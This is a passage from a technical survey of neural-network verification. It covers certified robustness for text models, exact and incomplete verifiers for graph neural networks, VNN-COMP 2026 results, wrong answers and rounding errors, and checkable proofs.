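Text-CRS, a later framework, extends smoothing to reordered, inserted and deleted words, using a different kind of random noise for each. The settings in the table come from the survey by Casadio and colleagues. CISS is the method proposed in the causal-intervention paper.

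| Method | Parameters, roughly | Copies per input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 100 million | 5,000 | 99% |
| RanMASK | 100 million | 5,000 | 95% |
| CISS | 100 million | 30,050 | 99.9% |
| Text-CRS | Up to 100 million | 20,000 | 99.9% |

### Proof against confidence

For word substitution, the choice between IBP and smoothing depends mostly on the size of the network. The networks in the survey that were trained and certified with IBP have about 100,000 parameters. In the causal-intervention paper, IBP gave no usable result on BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Smoothing only requires running the network, and the largest smoothed model in the survey has about a billion parameters.

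This lets smoothing start from a more accurate classifier. *SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent on IMDB with BERT, against 74.2 per cent for the best network of Jia and colleagues. That comparison is between whole systems, though, and even the figures for smoothing alone are inconsistent across papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45 per cent for CISS on IMDB and presents this as well ahead of all its rivals, including SAFER, so the two smoothing figures can hardly come from the same test. Certified accuracies from different papers can be ranked only if the synonym lists and test reviews match.

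The IBP certificate also has no chance of error, apart from rounding, whereas smoothing at 95 per cent confidence could slightly overstate certified accuracy. Raising the confidence weakens the guarantee only a little. In the example above, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent lowers the guaranteed share for two words from 0.533 to 0.528.

Computation at run time is harder to reduce. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, whereas smoothing with 5,000 copies of each review would take five million runs of a much larger network. The IBP-trained network also needs only one run to classify an ordinary input. The smoothed classifier predicts by a vote over sampled copies, so it has to keep sampling after deployment. Plain BERT is faster, but the certificate does not cover it.

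### Certificates since 2025

Recent work has broadened the guarantees more than it has improved accuracy. Xie and Alanwar's 2026 certificates cover up to eight synonyms per word, like those of Jia and colleagues, and also cover a repeated context of any length. Their best network is close to the 2019 convolutional network in both certified and ordinary accuracy, although its guarantee is broader and the synonym lists may differ.

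For transformers, verifiers still usually prove that the label stays the same within a ball around one word's embedding, as in the 2026 work of Liu and colleagues. To learn which synonyms this covers, one would have to measure their distances from the original word and check which fall inside the ball. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* certifies fairness instead. The properties proved for GPT-2 concern its most-attended token and its replacement networks, and do not cover rewording a prompt.

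Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the size of language models. They put the limit of α,β-CROWN at tens of millions of parameters, whereas even BERT's base version has 110 million. They propose instead certifying a small classifier that screens questions before they reach the language model and diverts sensitive ones to a system with fixed answers. Their identity and medical classifiers are prototypes of such filters. Ladner and colleagues' 2026 competition still used the related safeNLP benchmark.

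The small classifiers were much better at catching sensitive questions than a chatbot given instructions to do so. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, to give a fixed reply to every sensitive question. On a scale from 0 to 100 that balances missed questions against false alarms, Vicuna scored 55 for identity questions and 64 for medical ones, while classifiers trained on the boxes scored 91 and 95. Vicuna dates from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. But instructing a chatbot gives no guarantee, whereas the filter provably catches any question whose embedding falls inside a certified box.

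## What carries over to graph neural networks

Replacing a word changes a network's input values. Adding or deleting an edge in a graph also changes which values the network combines, so a certificate for a graph network may have to cover changes to the computation as well as the input.

Graph networks classify single vertices, such as papers in a citation network, or whole graphs, such as molecules. Each vertex starts with a list of attributes. In every layer of a message-passing network, the list h_v at vertex v becomes

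ReLU(W₁h_v + W₂m_v + b)

where the message m_v combines the lists of v's neighbours, entry by entry, by taking their sum, maximum or mean. All vertices share the same weights. The last layer has no ReLU and gives one score per class. To classify a whole graph, the network adds up the final lists of all vertices and applies one more affine layer.

After K layers, the scores at a vertex depend only on vertices at most K edges away. If the attacker can only delete edges, no new vertices can come within that distance, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the graph.

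### Perturbation sets with budgets

A typical perturbation set gives each attribute a range and lists the edges that an attacker may add or delete. A global budget limits the number of changed edges in the whole graph, and a local budget limits the number at each vertex. With 20 deletable edges, there are 211 possible graphs under a global budget of 2 and 616,666 under a global budget of 10. In each graph, the attributes can also vary continuously.

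The perturbation sets for sequences were either continuous, like a ball around an embedding, or finite, like a list of synonyms. The set for graphs mixes the two, and its budget resembles a limit on the number of changed words. But deleting an edge directly affects every layer, because the edge carries a message in each one, whereas a changed word enters the network only at the input.

Allowing edge additions makes the set of possible perturbations much larger. The citation graph Cora has 2,708 vertices and 5,429 edges, but more than 7 million ordered pairs of vertices that an edge could join. Experiments on large graphs therefore usually allow only deletions or additions from a short list.

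### An uncertain edge as a product

If only the attributes can change, sum and mean aggregation are affine, so a network that uses them is an ordinary feedforward ReLU network. Linear bounds, branching and the mixed-integer encoding of ReLU then apply unchanged. Max aggregation needs the same treatment as max pooling.

An uncertain edge contributes c = a·h to the sum, where h is the neighbour's value and a is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent. This is a product of two uncertain quantities, like a query times a key. If h lies between l and u, the four planes used for attention become

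la ≤ c ≤ ua
h − u(1 − a) ≤ c ≤ h − l(1 − a)

Because the edge variable a can only be 0 or 1, these planes determine the product c = ah exactly, whereas in attention they only enclose it. They give c = 0 when a = 0 and c = h when a = 1. Splitting on an edge therefore removes all the error in the product, just as splitting a ReLU removes all the error in its relaxation.

### One vertex with three neighbours

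Suppose a vertex has three neighbours with values 1, 2 and h, where h lies between 4 and 6, and the attacker may delete the edge to the third neighbour.

| Aggregation | Edge present | Edge deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 to 9 | 3 |
| Maximum | 4 to 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.33 to 3 | 1.5 |

The sum is 3 + c, which is affine once the four inequalities describe c. The mean is (3 + c)/(2 + a), so the verifier has to divide by the degree (the number of neighbours), which is uncertain. If it bounds the total (3 to 9) and the degree (2 to 3) separately, it can only bound the mean between 1 and 4.5. Suppose the correct class's score is the mean and its only rival's score is always 1.2. The network is robust, but these bounds cannot prove it because they allow a mean below 1.2.

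The division in softmax causes the same problem, but its denominator varies continuously. A node's degree is a whole number, and a small perturbation budget allows only a few values, so the verifier can bound the mean separately for degree 3 and degree 2. The lowest value is then 1.5, which proves robustness.

The verifier GNNev, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, bounds the mean of the neighbours' values for any budget of deletions and additions. For each possible number of deletions and additions, it picks the neighbours that push the mean furthest up or down. Liu and colleagues prove that these are the tightest bounds on one aggregated value that the budget and the ranges of the neighbours' values allow.

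Deleting an edge can also change the mean when it leaves the sum and maximum unchanged. If the third neighbour's value were 0, deleting its edge would leave the sum at 3 and the maximum at 2 but raise the mean from 1 to 1.5. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues found networks with mean aggregation less robust to deletions on Cora, on a second citation graph called CiteSeer, and on Amazon, a graph of user accounts for detecting fraud.

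### Exact verification with a solver

Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, encode a network with sum aggregation as one mixed-integer program. Their tool, SCIP-MPNN, uses the limit on how many edges the attacker can change to tighten the bounds on each sum. If a vertex has five neighbours with positive values and the attacker can delete two edges, at least three neighbours remain, so the lower bound on the sum is the total of the three smallest values instead of 0.

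Tests on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs, used several budgets. With the open-source solver SCIP, the tighter bounds reduced the average time from 606 to 231 seconds and raised the number of solved problems from 5,579 to 5,831 out of 5,915. Recomputing the bounds after every split was no faster on average, at 246 seconds.

GNNev also uses mixed-integer programming, but it allows all three aggregations and changes to attributes. It gives each changeable edge a binary variable for whether the attacker has changed it. An existing edge contributes h if unchanged and 0 if changed, while a missing edge contributes 0 if unchanged and h if changed. The budgets limit how many edges the attacker can change. For the mean, GNNev adds the constraint that the degree times the mean equals the total.

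The published constraint for max aggregation can be wrong when all the remaining neighbours have negative values, because it also counts absent edges as zeros. For example, if the only remaining neighbour has the value −1, the constraint gives 0 instead of −1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the encoding is correct as long as the original attributes are never negative either.

Instead of encoding the whole network at once, GNNev works backwards from the output:

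1. Compute bounds for every layer.
2. Give the solver only the last layer and the bounds on its inputs, and search for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, the network is robust, because the omitted layers could only have ruled out more possibilities.
4. Otherwise add the layer before and search again, keeping what the solver has already learned.
5. If a solution remains once every layer is included, it is a real counterexample.

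This saves work because the last layer involves only the target vertex and its neighbours, while earlier layers involve many more. The gain is moderate. With sum aggregation and a budget of 2, this approach reduced the average time from 9.2 to 7.8 seconds on Cora and from 13.4 to 10.1 on CiteSeer. A non-robust network always needs every round.

Liu and colleagues compared the tools on three-layer networks with sum aggregation. They allowed only deletions and limited each task to 300 seconds. MUTAG is a set of 188 molecules. The times are averages over solved tasks.

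| Data | Tasks | Budget | SCIP-MPNN solved | GNNev solved | SCIP-MPNN seconds | GNNev seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 10 | 2,706 | 2,708 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 2 | 3,307 | 3,312 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 50 | 3,305 | 3,295 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 167 | 185 | 111.6 | 37.9 |
| MUTAG | 188 | 10 | 70 | 136 | 212.5 | 79.4 |
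| ENZYMES | 600 | 2 | 491 | 495 | 121.5 | 106.2 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 5 | 35 | 152 | 255.2 | 85.2 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 50 | 20 | 544 | 291.2 | 56.8 |

GNNev's advantage is largest on whole graphs, where every vertex matters. On ENZYMES it solved 544 tasks with a budget of 50 but only 152 with a budget of 5, because counterexamples are easy to find when the attacker can delete 50 edges. Only 2 of the 544 were robust, compared with 43 of the 152.

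SCIP-MPNN did much better on ENZYMES in the tests by Hojny and colleagues, but those tests allowed two hours per problem and used networks half as wide. The tests also used strict local budgets. In the main experiment, only vertices whose degree was within one of the graph's maximum could gain or lose an edge.

These verdicts are weaker than they look. SCIP-MPNN checks only one fixed rival class, and GNNev did the same in this comparison. Cora has seven classes, so a "robust" verdict there leaves five rivals unchecked. Liu and colleagues also ran SCIP-MPNN with the commercial solver Gurobi, and a later paper on the verifier RobLight reports that a bug in this version can make it miss counterexamples. Hojny and colleagues had noticed that SCIP and Gurobi gave conflicting verdicts on some problems, and they left those problems out of their results. If they tested ten budgets, as their plots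 suggest, they left out 291 of 1,880 problems on MUTAG.

Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 vertices each from Amazon and Yelp, a graph of reviews also used for fraud detection. Each sampled vertex had at most 200 vertices within three steps. They did not run SCIP-MPNN on either graph. On Amazon, changing only the username length to a value from 1 to 10 was enough to alter the mean-aggregation network's prediction for 29.1 per cent of the vertices. GNNev finished every task in which a single attribute could change.

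Edge changes with sum aggregation were harder to verify, probably because the bounds widen so quickly from layer to layer. On Yelp, with one deletion allowed, the average gap between a neuron's upper and lower bounds was 1.8 in the first layer, 29 in the second and 712 in the third. With mean aggregation, the third-layer gap was 12. The networks differ in their weights as well as their aggregation, so not all of this difference comes from the bounds.

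### Branching on edges without a solver

RobLight, which Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) introduced in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, does not call a solver. It uses branch and bound and splits only on edges:

1. Run the network on the permitted graph closest to the original. If it misclassifies the vertex, this is a counterexample.
2. Otherwise compute interval bounds that cover every way of settling the uncertain edges. If the correct class's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound, this case is finished. (The paper prints this test with the two classes swapped, evidently by mistake.)
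3. If neither test settles the case, pick an uncertain edge and split into a case where it is present and one where it is absent. Whichever case differs from the original graph uses up one unit of the budget.

When no uncertain edges remain, running the network gives the exact answer, so the method is exact even though its interval bounds are crude.

Several refinements make RobLight fast. It splits the edges closest to the target vertex first, and after each split it recomputes only the values that the edge can affect. It also multiplies by the weights before aggregating, which tightens the bounds. For example, if a neighbour has the list (1, 1) and the weights are 1 and −1, its contribution is 0 whether or not the edge exists, but bounding the two entries separately would give a range of −1 to 1. On the Cora tasks that every version solved, with sum aggregation, RobLight took 0.002 seconds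 on average, compared with 5.1 seconds without any refinements.

Lu and colleagues compared all three tools on four-layer networks with sum aggregation, budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, one rival class and a 300-second time limit. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are smaller graphs.

| Data | Tasks | RobLight solved | GNNev solved | SCIP-MPNN solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 10,812 | 7,509 | 8,912 |
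| CiteSeer | 13,248 | 13,222 | 12,193 | 12,935 |
| Cornell | 732 | 732 | 627 | 691 |
| Texas | 732 | 731 | 611 | 650 |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 992 | 768 | 844 |

RobLight averaged 0.36 seconds on the Cora tasks it solved, compared with 27 seconds for GNNev and 54 for SCIP-MPNN on those they solved. SCIP-MPNN solved more tasks than GNNev on all five graphs, although GNNev had mostly done better with three layers. The extra layer may be responsible, but so may the solver, because this test ran SCIP-MPNN with SCIP instead of Gurobi.

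RobLight handled the uncertain degree without particular difficulty. When it checked every rival class on Cora, it solved all 10,832 tasks with mean aggregation, 10,826 with sum and 10,813 with maximum. Fixing the edges around a vertex also fixes its degree, which makes the mean affine. The maximum is hardest because the weights can't be applied before aggregation.

RobLight can also find the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. On Cora with sum aggregation, 1,447 of the 2,708 vertices kept their class whatever the attacker deleted, 580 could lose it after a single deletion, and RobLight timed out on 17.

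RobLight does not handle changes to attributes. Liu and colleagues add that, unlike mixed-integer methods, it cannot produce a proof that a separate program could check. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and 32 numbers per vertex.

### Incomplete verifiers

Most incomplete methods target graph convolutional networks, which divide each neighbour's contribution by √(d_v d_w), where d_v and d_w are the degrees of the two vertices, counting each vertex as its own neighbour. Deleting one edge therefore also changes the contributions along other edges. In the three-neighbour example, d_v falls from 4 to 3, so the factor 1/√d_v on every remaining contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

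Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, were the first to handle uncertain attributes and uncertain edges together in these networks. They let the weight of each uncertain edge take any value from 0 to 1, bound 1/√d between two curves, where d is a node's degree, and multiply the results using polynomial zonotopes, which keep products of noise terms. Earlier convex relaxations treated attributes and edges separately. The relaxations for edges assumed a network that divides by the degree d_v alone, so their proofs do not apply to the usual graph convolutional network.

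The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of uncertain edges, whereas the number of possible graphs doubles with each added uncertain edge. But for three layers, the bound on the number of terms grows with the ninth power of the number of edges, so a long computation may need to merge terms and lose precision.

Ladner and colleagues tested three-layer networks with tanh activations, which the ReLU encodings in GNNev and SCIP-MPNN do not cover. With attribute changes of up to 0.001, they certified almost all graphs in a set of proteins but fewer in ENZYMES. They suggest that low node degrees partly explain the difference, since 1/√d, where d is a node's degree, changes faster when d is small. For example, 1/√d falls from 0.71 to 0.58 between degrees 2 and 3, but only from 0.224 to 0.218 between degrees 20 and 21.

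Unlike the exact tools, this method finds no counterexamples, and it cannot use a budget, meaning a limit on how many edges the attacker can change. If 20 edges are uncertain, it has to cover all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million graphs, even if the attacker can change only two edges and only 211 of those graphs are possible. A certificate is therefore stronger than necessary, and the method cannot certify some networks that are robust within the budget.

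Linear bound propagation has made less progress on graph neural networks. Hojny and colleagues explain that uncertain edges break the linear relation between layers that CROWN and DeepPoly rely on. This obstacle looks more practical than fundamental, since verifiers for transformers already use planes to bound products of two uncertain numbers. Those bounds would be loose until the verifier split on the edges, as RobLight does.

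In *NNV3*, the newest tool, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) propagate star sets exactly through affine message passing and relax only the ReLUs. They allow uncertainty in the node and edge features, and apply the method to networks that predict voltages and power flows in electricity grids.

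## Competition results and tests of the verifiers themselves

Hojny and colleagues would not have noticed that two solvers gave conflicting verdicts if they had run only one. Developers enter their verifiers in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where the organisers compare them by running them all on the same problems. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools.

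### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network in ONNX format, a property in VNN-LIB format and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor, and ten of the thirteen tools ran on the latter.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They cannot check a proof this way, so they accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample for the same problem.

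Problems of the same kind form a benchmark. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 problems the same weight as one of 1,080. Negative totals count as zero. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top five tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth:

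| Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and other methods from older verifiers with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Its score was within 3 per cent of that of the winner, α,β-CROWN. More than half of the gap came from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

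The verifier SuperSimple runs an attack and then linear bound propagation, without branching. It still settled 46 per cent of all problems. These included 149 of the 150 in a benchmark of malware classifiers, so that benchmark is no longer useful for telling good verifiers from basic ones.

The competition also indicates progress on older problems. It still uses the collision-avoidance networks that took Reluplex days to check in 2017, now with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems.

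### Sequence models in the competition

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network. One uses sensor readings over time to predict when an aircraft part will wear out, but its networks are convolutional. The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV say that their tools support recurrent networks, but the competition does not test this.

Transformers appear mainly in a benchmark of two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 images. They have two and three layers, three attention heads each, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. As in the GenBaB tests, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255. The designers removed the easiest images and those whose classification an attack could change, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

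Within the 100-second limit per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. Because of the filtering, these figures do not measure the share of ordinary images that the tools can certify. The networks also classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

Another benchmark, cGAN, has networks with up to 68 million parameters, and some of its image generators also contain vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of its 21 problems. But only five input numbers can vary, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier can split five ranges into small pieces, but this is impractical with thousands of ranges, so the result does not show that verifiers can handle large transformers when the whole input may change.

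The safeNLP benchmark comes from Casadio and colleagues' work on boxes around the embeddings of altered sentences, so it tests only a small fully connected classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, not the sentence encoder. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662, though these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence.

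The competition's extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, may include another sequence model. Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark smart_turn_multimodal_2026 without describing it. It shares its name with *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model of about 20 million parameters that predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished. That model includes the encoder of Whisper Tiny, a speech-recognition transformer. If the benchmark uses Smart Turn Multimodal, it is the most realistic sequence model in the competition. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50 of the benchmark's problems, so none could be certified.

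### Wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. These errors include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as proofs that another tool refuted, so not every error is a false claim of robustness.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
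| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so we can learn little about its proofs from its total. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on the 86 safeNLP problems it got wrong, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark instead of zero and overtaken PyRAT for third place.

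The competition can miss false proofs because it detects them only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in about a second each, whereas α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of them. Marabou had also reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark in 2023, but *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that those results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT may have found a much better method, but the other tools cannot refute its results here because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples. ACT also made errors elsewhere and did not enter the benchmark designed to catch false proofs. Until someone checks its results independently, α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are better evidence of what verifiers can do on these networks.

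Some answers earn points without being proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if nothing in the estimated range violates it. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. It still received full marks on two benchmarks, where its guesses were right or nobody refuted them. NNV and n2v, two tools from the same team, also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

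### Problems with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark can test a tool without comparing it to others, because the benchmark's designer knows every answer in advance. It encodes 100 random Boolean formulas, half with a solution and half without, as ReLU networks, in much the same way as the NP-hardness proof. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly.

These artificial networks have only one hidden layer, and a verifier may fail on others. NeuralSAT was also perfect on SAT ReLU, despite its 94 errors elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks that contain counterexamples in places where an attack is unlikely to find them:

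1. Generate a set of inputs with correct labels. For half of them, choose a random point in the perturbation set, well away from the original input, and assign it a wrong class.
2. Train the network to misclassify these points, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make them easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist attacks everywhere else. Each step uses perturbations from several recent rounds, because training only on the newest ones tends to undo earlier progress.
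4. Run a stronger attack and discard every problem where it finds a counterexample, or where the planted point did not end up in the wrong class.

A verifier has a bug if it claims a proof for a problem with a planted counterexample. The benchmark also keeps inputs without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume every problem has a counterexample. The original collection had 26 networks, including transformers, with 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

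*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every problem in the competition's 2025 version had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have hidden a bug by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version was more varied, and five tools each reported proofs for 14 of its 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 and made no mistakes, which put it first on this benchmark. PyRAT found 7 and also made no mistakes.

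Such a test can prove that a verifier is unsound, but passing it does not prove soundness. The 2026 version also contains only a feedforward and a residual network with ReLUs, so it cannot reveal a bug in the rules for softmax or for products of queries and keys.

### Rounding errors

A verifier with a correct algorithm and no ordinary bugs can still give a false proof because computers round numbers. If the true smallest margin is −0.0000001 and rounding errors raise the verifier's lower bound to 0.0000001, the verifier certifies a network that is not robust. Outward rounding, as in DeepZ, prevents this.

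Rounding can also change what the network itself computes. A common 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, so between 16,777,216 and twice that value it can represent only even whole numbers. Consider a network that computes

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.9 whenever x lies between 0.9 and 1. But when the network runs, it rounds the sum in brackets to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. The proof, though correct for the mathematical function, does not hold for the program, and a verifier can detect this only if it also models the program's arithmetic.

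Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they add up thousands of products. The rounded total depends on the order of addition, which varies between processors and software libraries. When the margin is close to zero, this variation can change the answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) considers applying general software verifiers to the network's code, since these tools can model floating-point arithmetic directly.

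Rounding also makes it hard for the competition to judge counterexamples near the boundary. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the problem's constraints by no more than a small tolerance. A robust network could therefore count as non-robust, because the accepted input might lie just outside the perturbation set. Two tools could then give opposite answers, one correct for the original problem and the other for the relaxed one.

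Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX software, and what happens next depends on the output. Suppose a tool claims to have found an input where the margin is zero or less:

| Margin in the organisers' run | The tool with the counterexample | A tool that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00005 | Gains 10 points | Loses 150 points |
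| 0.00005 | Gains 10 points | Keeps its 10 points, unless another counterexample refutes it |
| 0.01 | Loses 150 points | Keeps its 10 points, unless another counterexample refutes it |

The tolerance on the output is 0.0001, so in the middle row two contradictory answers can both earn full marks. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They acknowledge that their own run also rounds its results and that a different software version could move a borderline case to another row.

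### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can record the steps of each proof so that a much simpler program can check them, which makes proofs as easy to check as counterexamples. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a way to do this for ReLU networks, and Marabou implements it.

The record is a tree of cases. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain exact verification illustrates what it contains. To prove that y = h₁ + h₂ never reaches 2.5, the verifier splits the neurons into "on" and "off". With h₁ on and h₂ off, y equals x₁ + x₂, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

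x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.5

Adding the first two inequalities gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. With both neurons on, y is 2x₁, and doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, again a contradiction. For each case, the verifier records the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution.

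The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right problem and that the cases cover every possibility. It also checks any tighter bounds that the verifier derived, then does the multiplication and addition for each case, without having to search for a proof. If a rounding error made the verifier's proof of a case invalid, the sum fails to produce a contradiction and the user gets a warning. A slower solver with exact arithmetic could then re-prove that case and replace the faulty part of the proof.

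The guarantee now depends on the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore rewrites it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, so that the checker can be proved correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

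So far, Marabou's proofs cover only piecewise-linear activation functions, which excludes softmax and the gates of an LSTM. Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce checkable proofs. Even a complete proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so checking one would not have revealed the rounding error in the example with 16,777,216.

NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on producing proofs, but the competition does not yet require them. Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal. It would settle doubts like those about ACT's 200 verdicts without a rival tool having to find a counterexample.

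### What a ranking leaves out

König and colleagues tested verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found that the best ones solved different problems, so the winner of a single ranking may not be the best choice for every problem. They used the Shapley value to measure how much each verifier adds to a group of others, averaging its contribution over every order in which the verifiers could join the group. The tests used about 16 years of processor time and one year on graphics processors.

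Suppose verifier A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, and verifier B solves problems 3 and 4. A contributes three problems if it is added first and two if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 2.5, and B's is 1.5. B solves fewer problems, but running both tools solves all four. Similarly, König and colleagues found that nnenum and PeregriNN had similar performance on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, but each solved many problems that the other could not. In 2026 nnenum came eleventh overall but solved every problem on two benchmarks.

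They also point out that developers see the competition's benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their tools to them. Someone with a new network usually runs a verifier with its standard settings and may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say they don't tune their tool this way, whereas NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much effort each team spent preparing.

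The results also depend on the benchmarks, which participants propose and vote into the regular track. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, but this does not explain its victory, because α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or tied, on all 17 others and scored slightly less than Vibecheck in total on its own seven. A more serious limitation is that the rankings cannot measure performance on kinds of network that nobody proposed, so an LSTM verifier could improve tenfold without affecting the results.

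Benchmark designers also select problems by difficulty, so the share that a tool solves is not the share it would solve in practice. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers trained for certification. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of them (5 per cent). He then drew 60 problems for the benchmark, 18 of them from these timeouts. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33.

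The five per cent of cases that timed out were unevenly distributed. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent of the test images on one network and timed out on 6.6 per cent. On a wider version of that network, it certified 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The true share of robust images therefore lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the narrower network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the winning verifier could not determine which network is more robust, even with more than a quarter of an hour per image.
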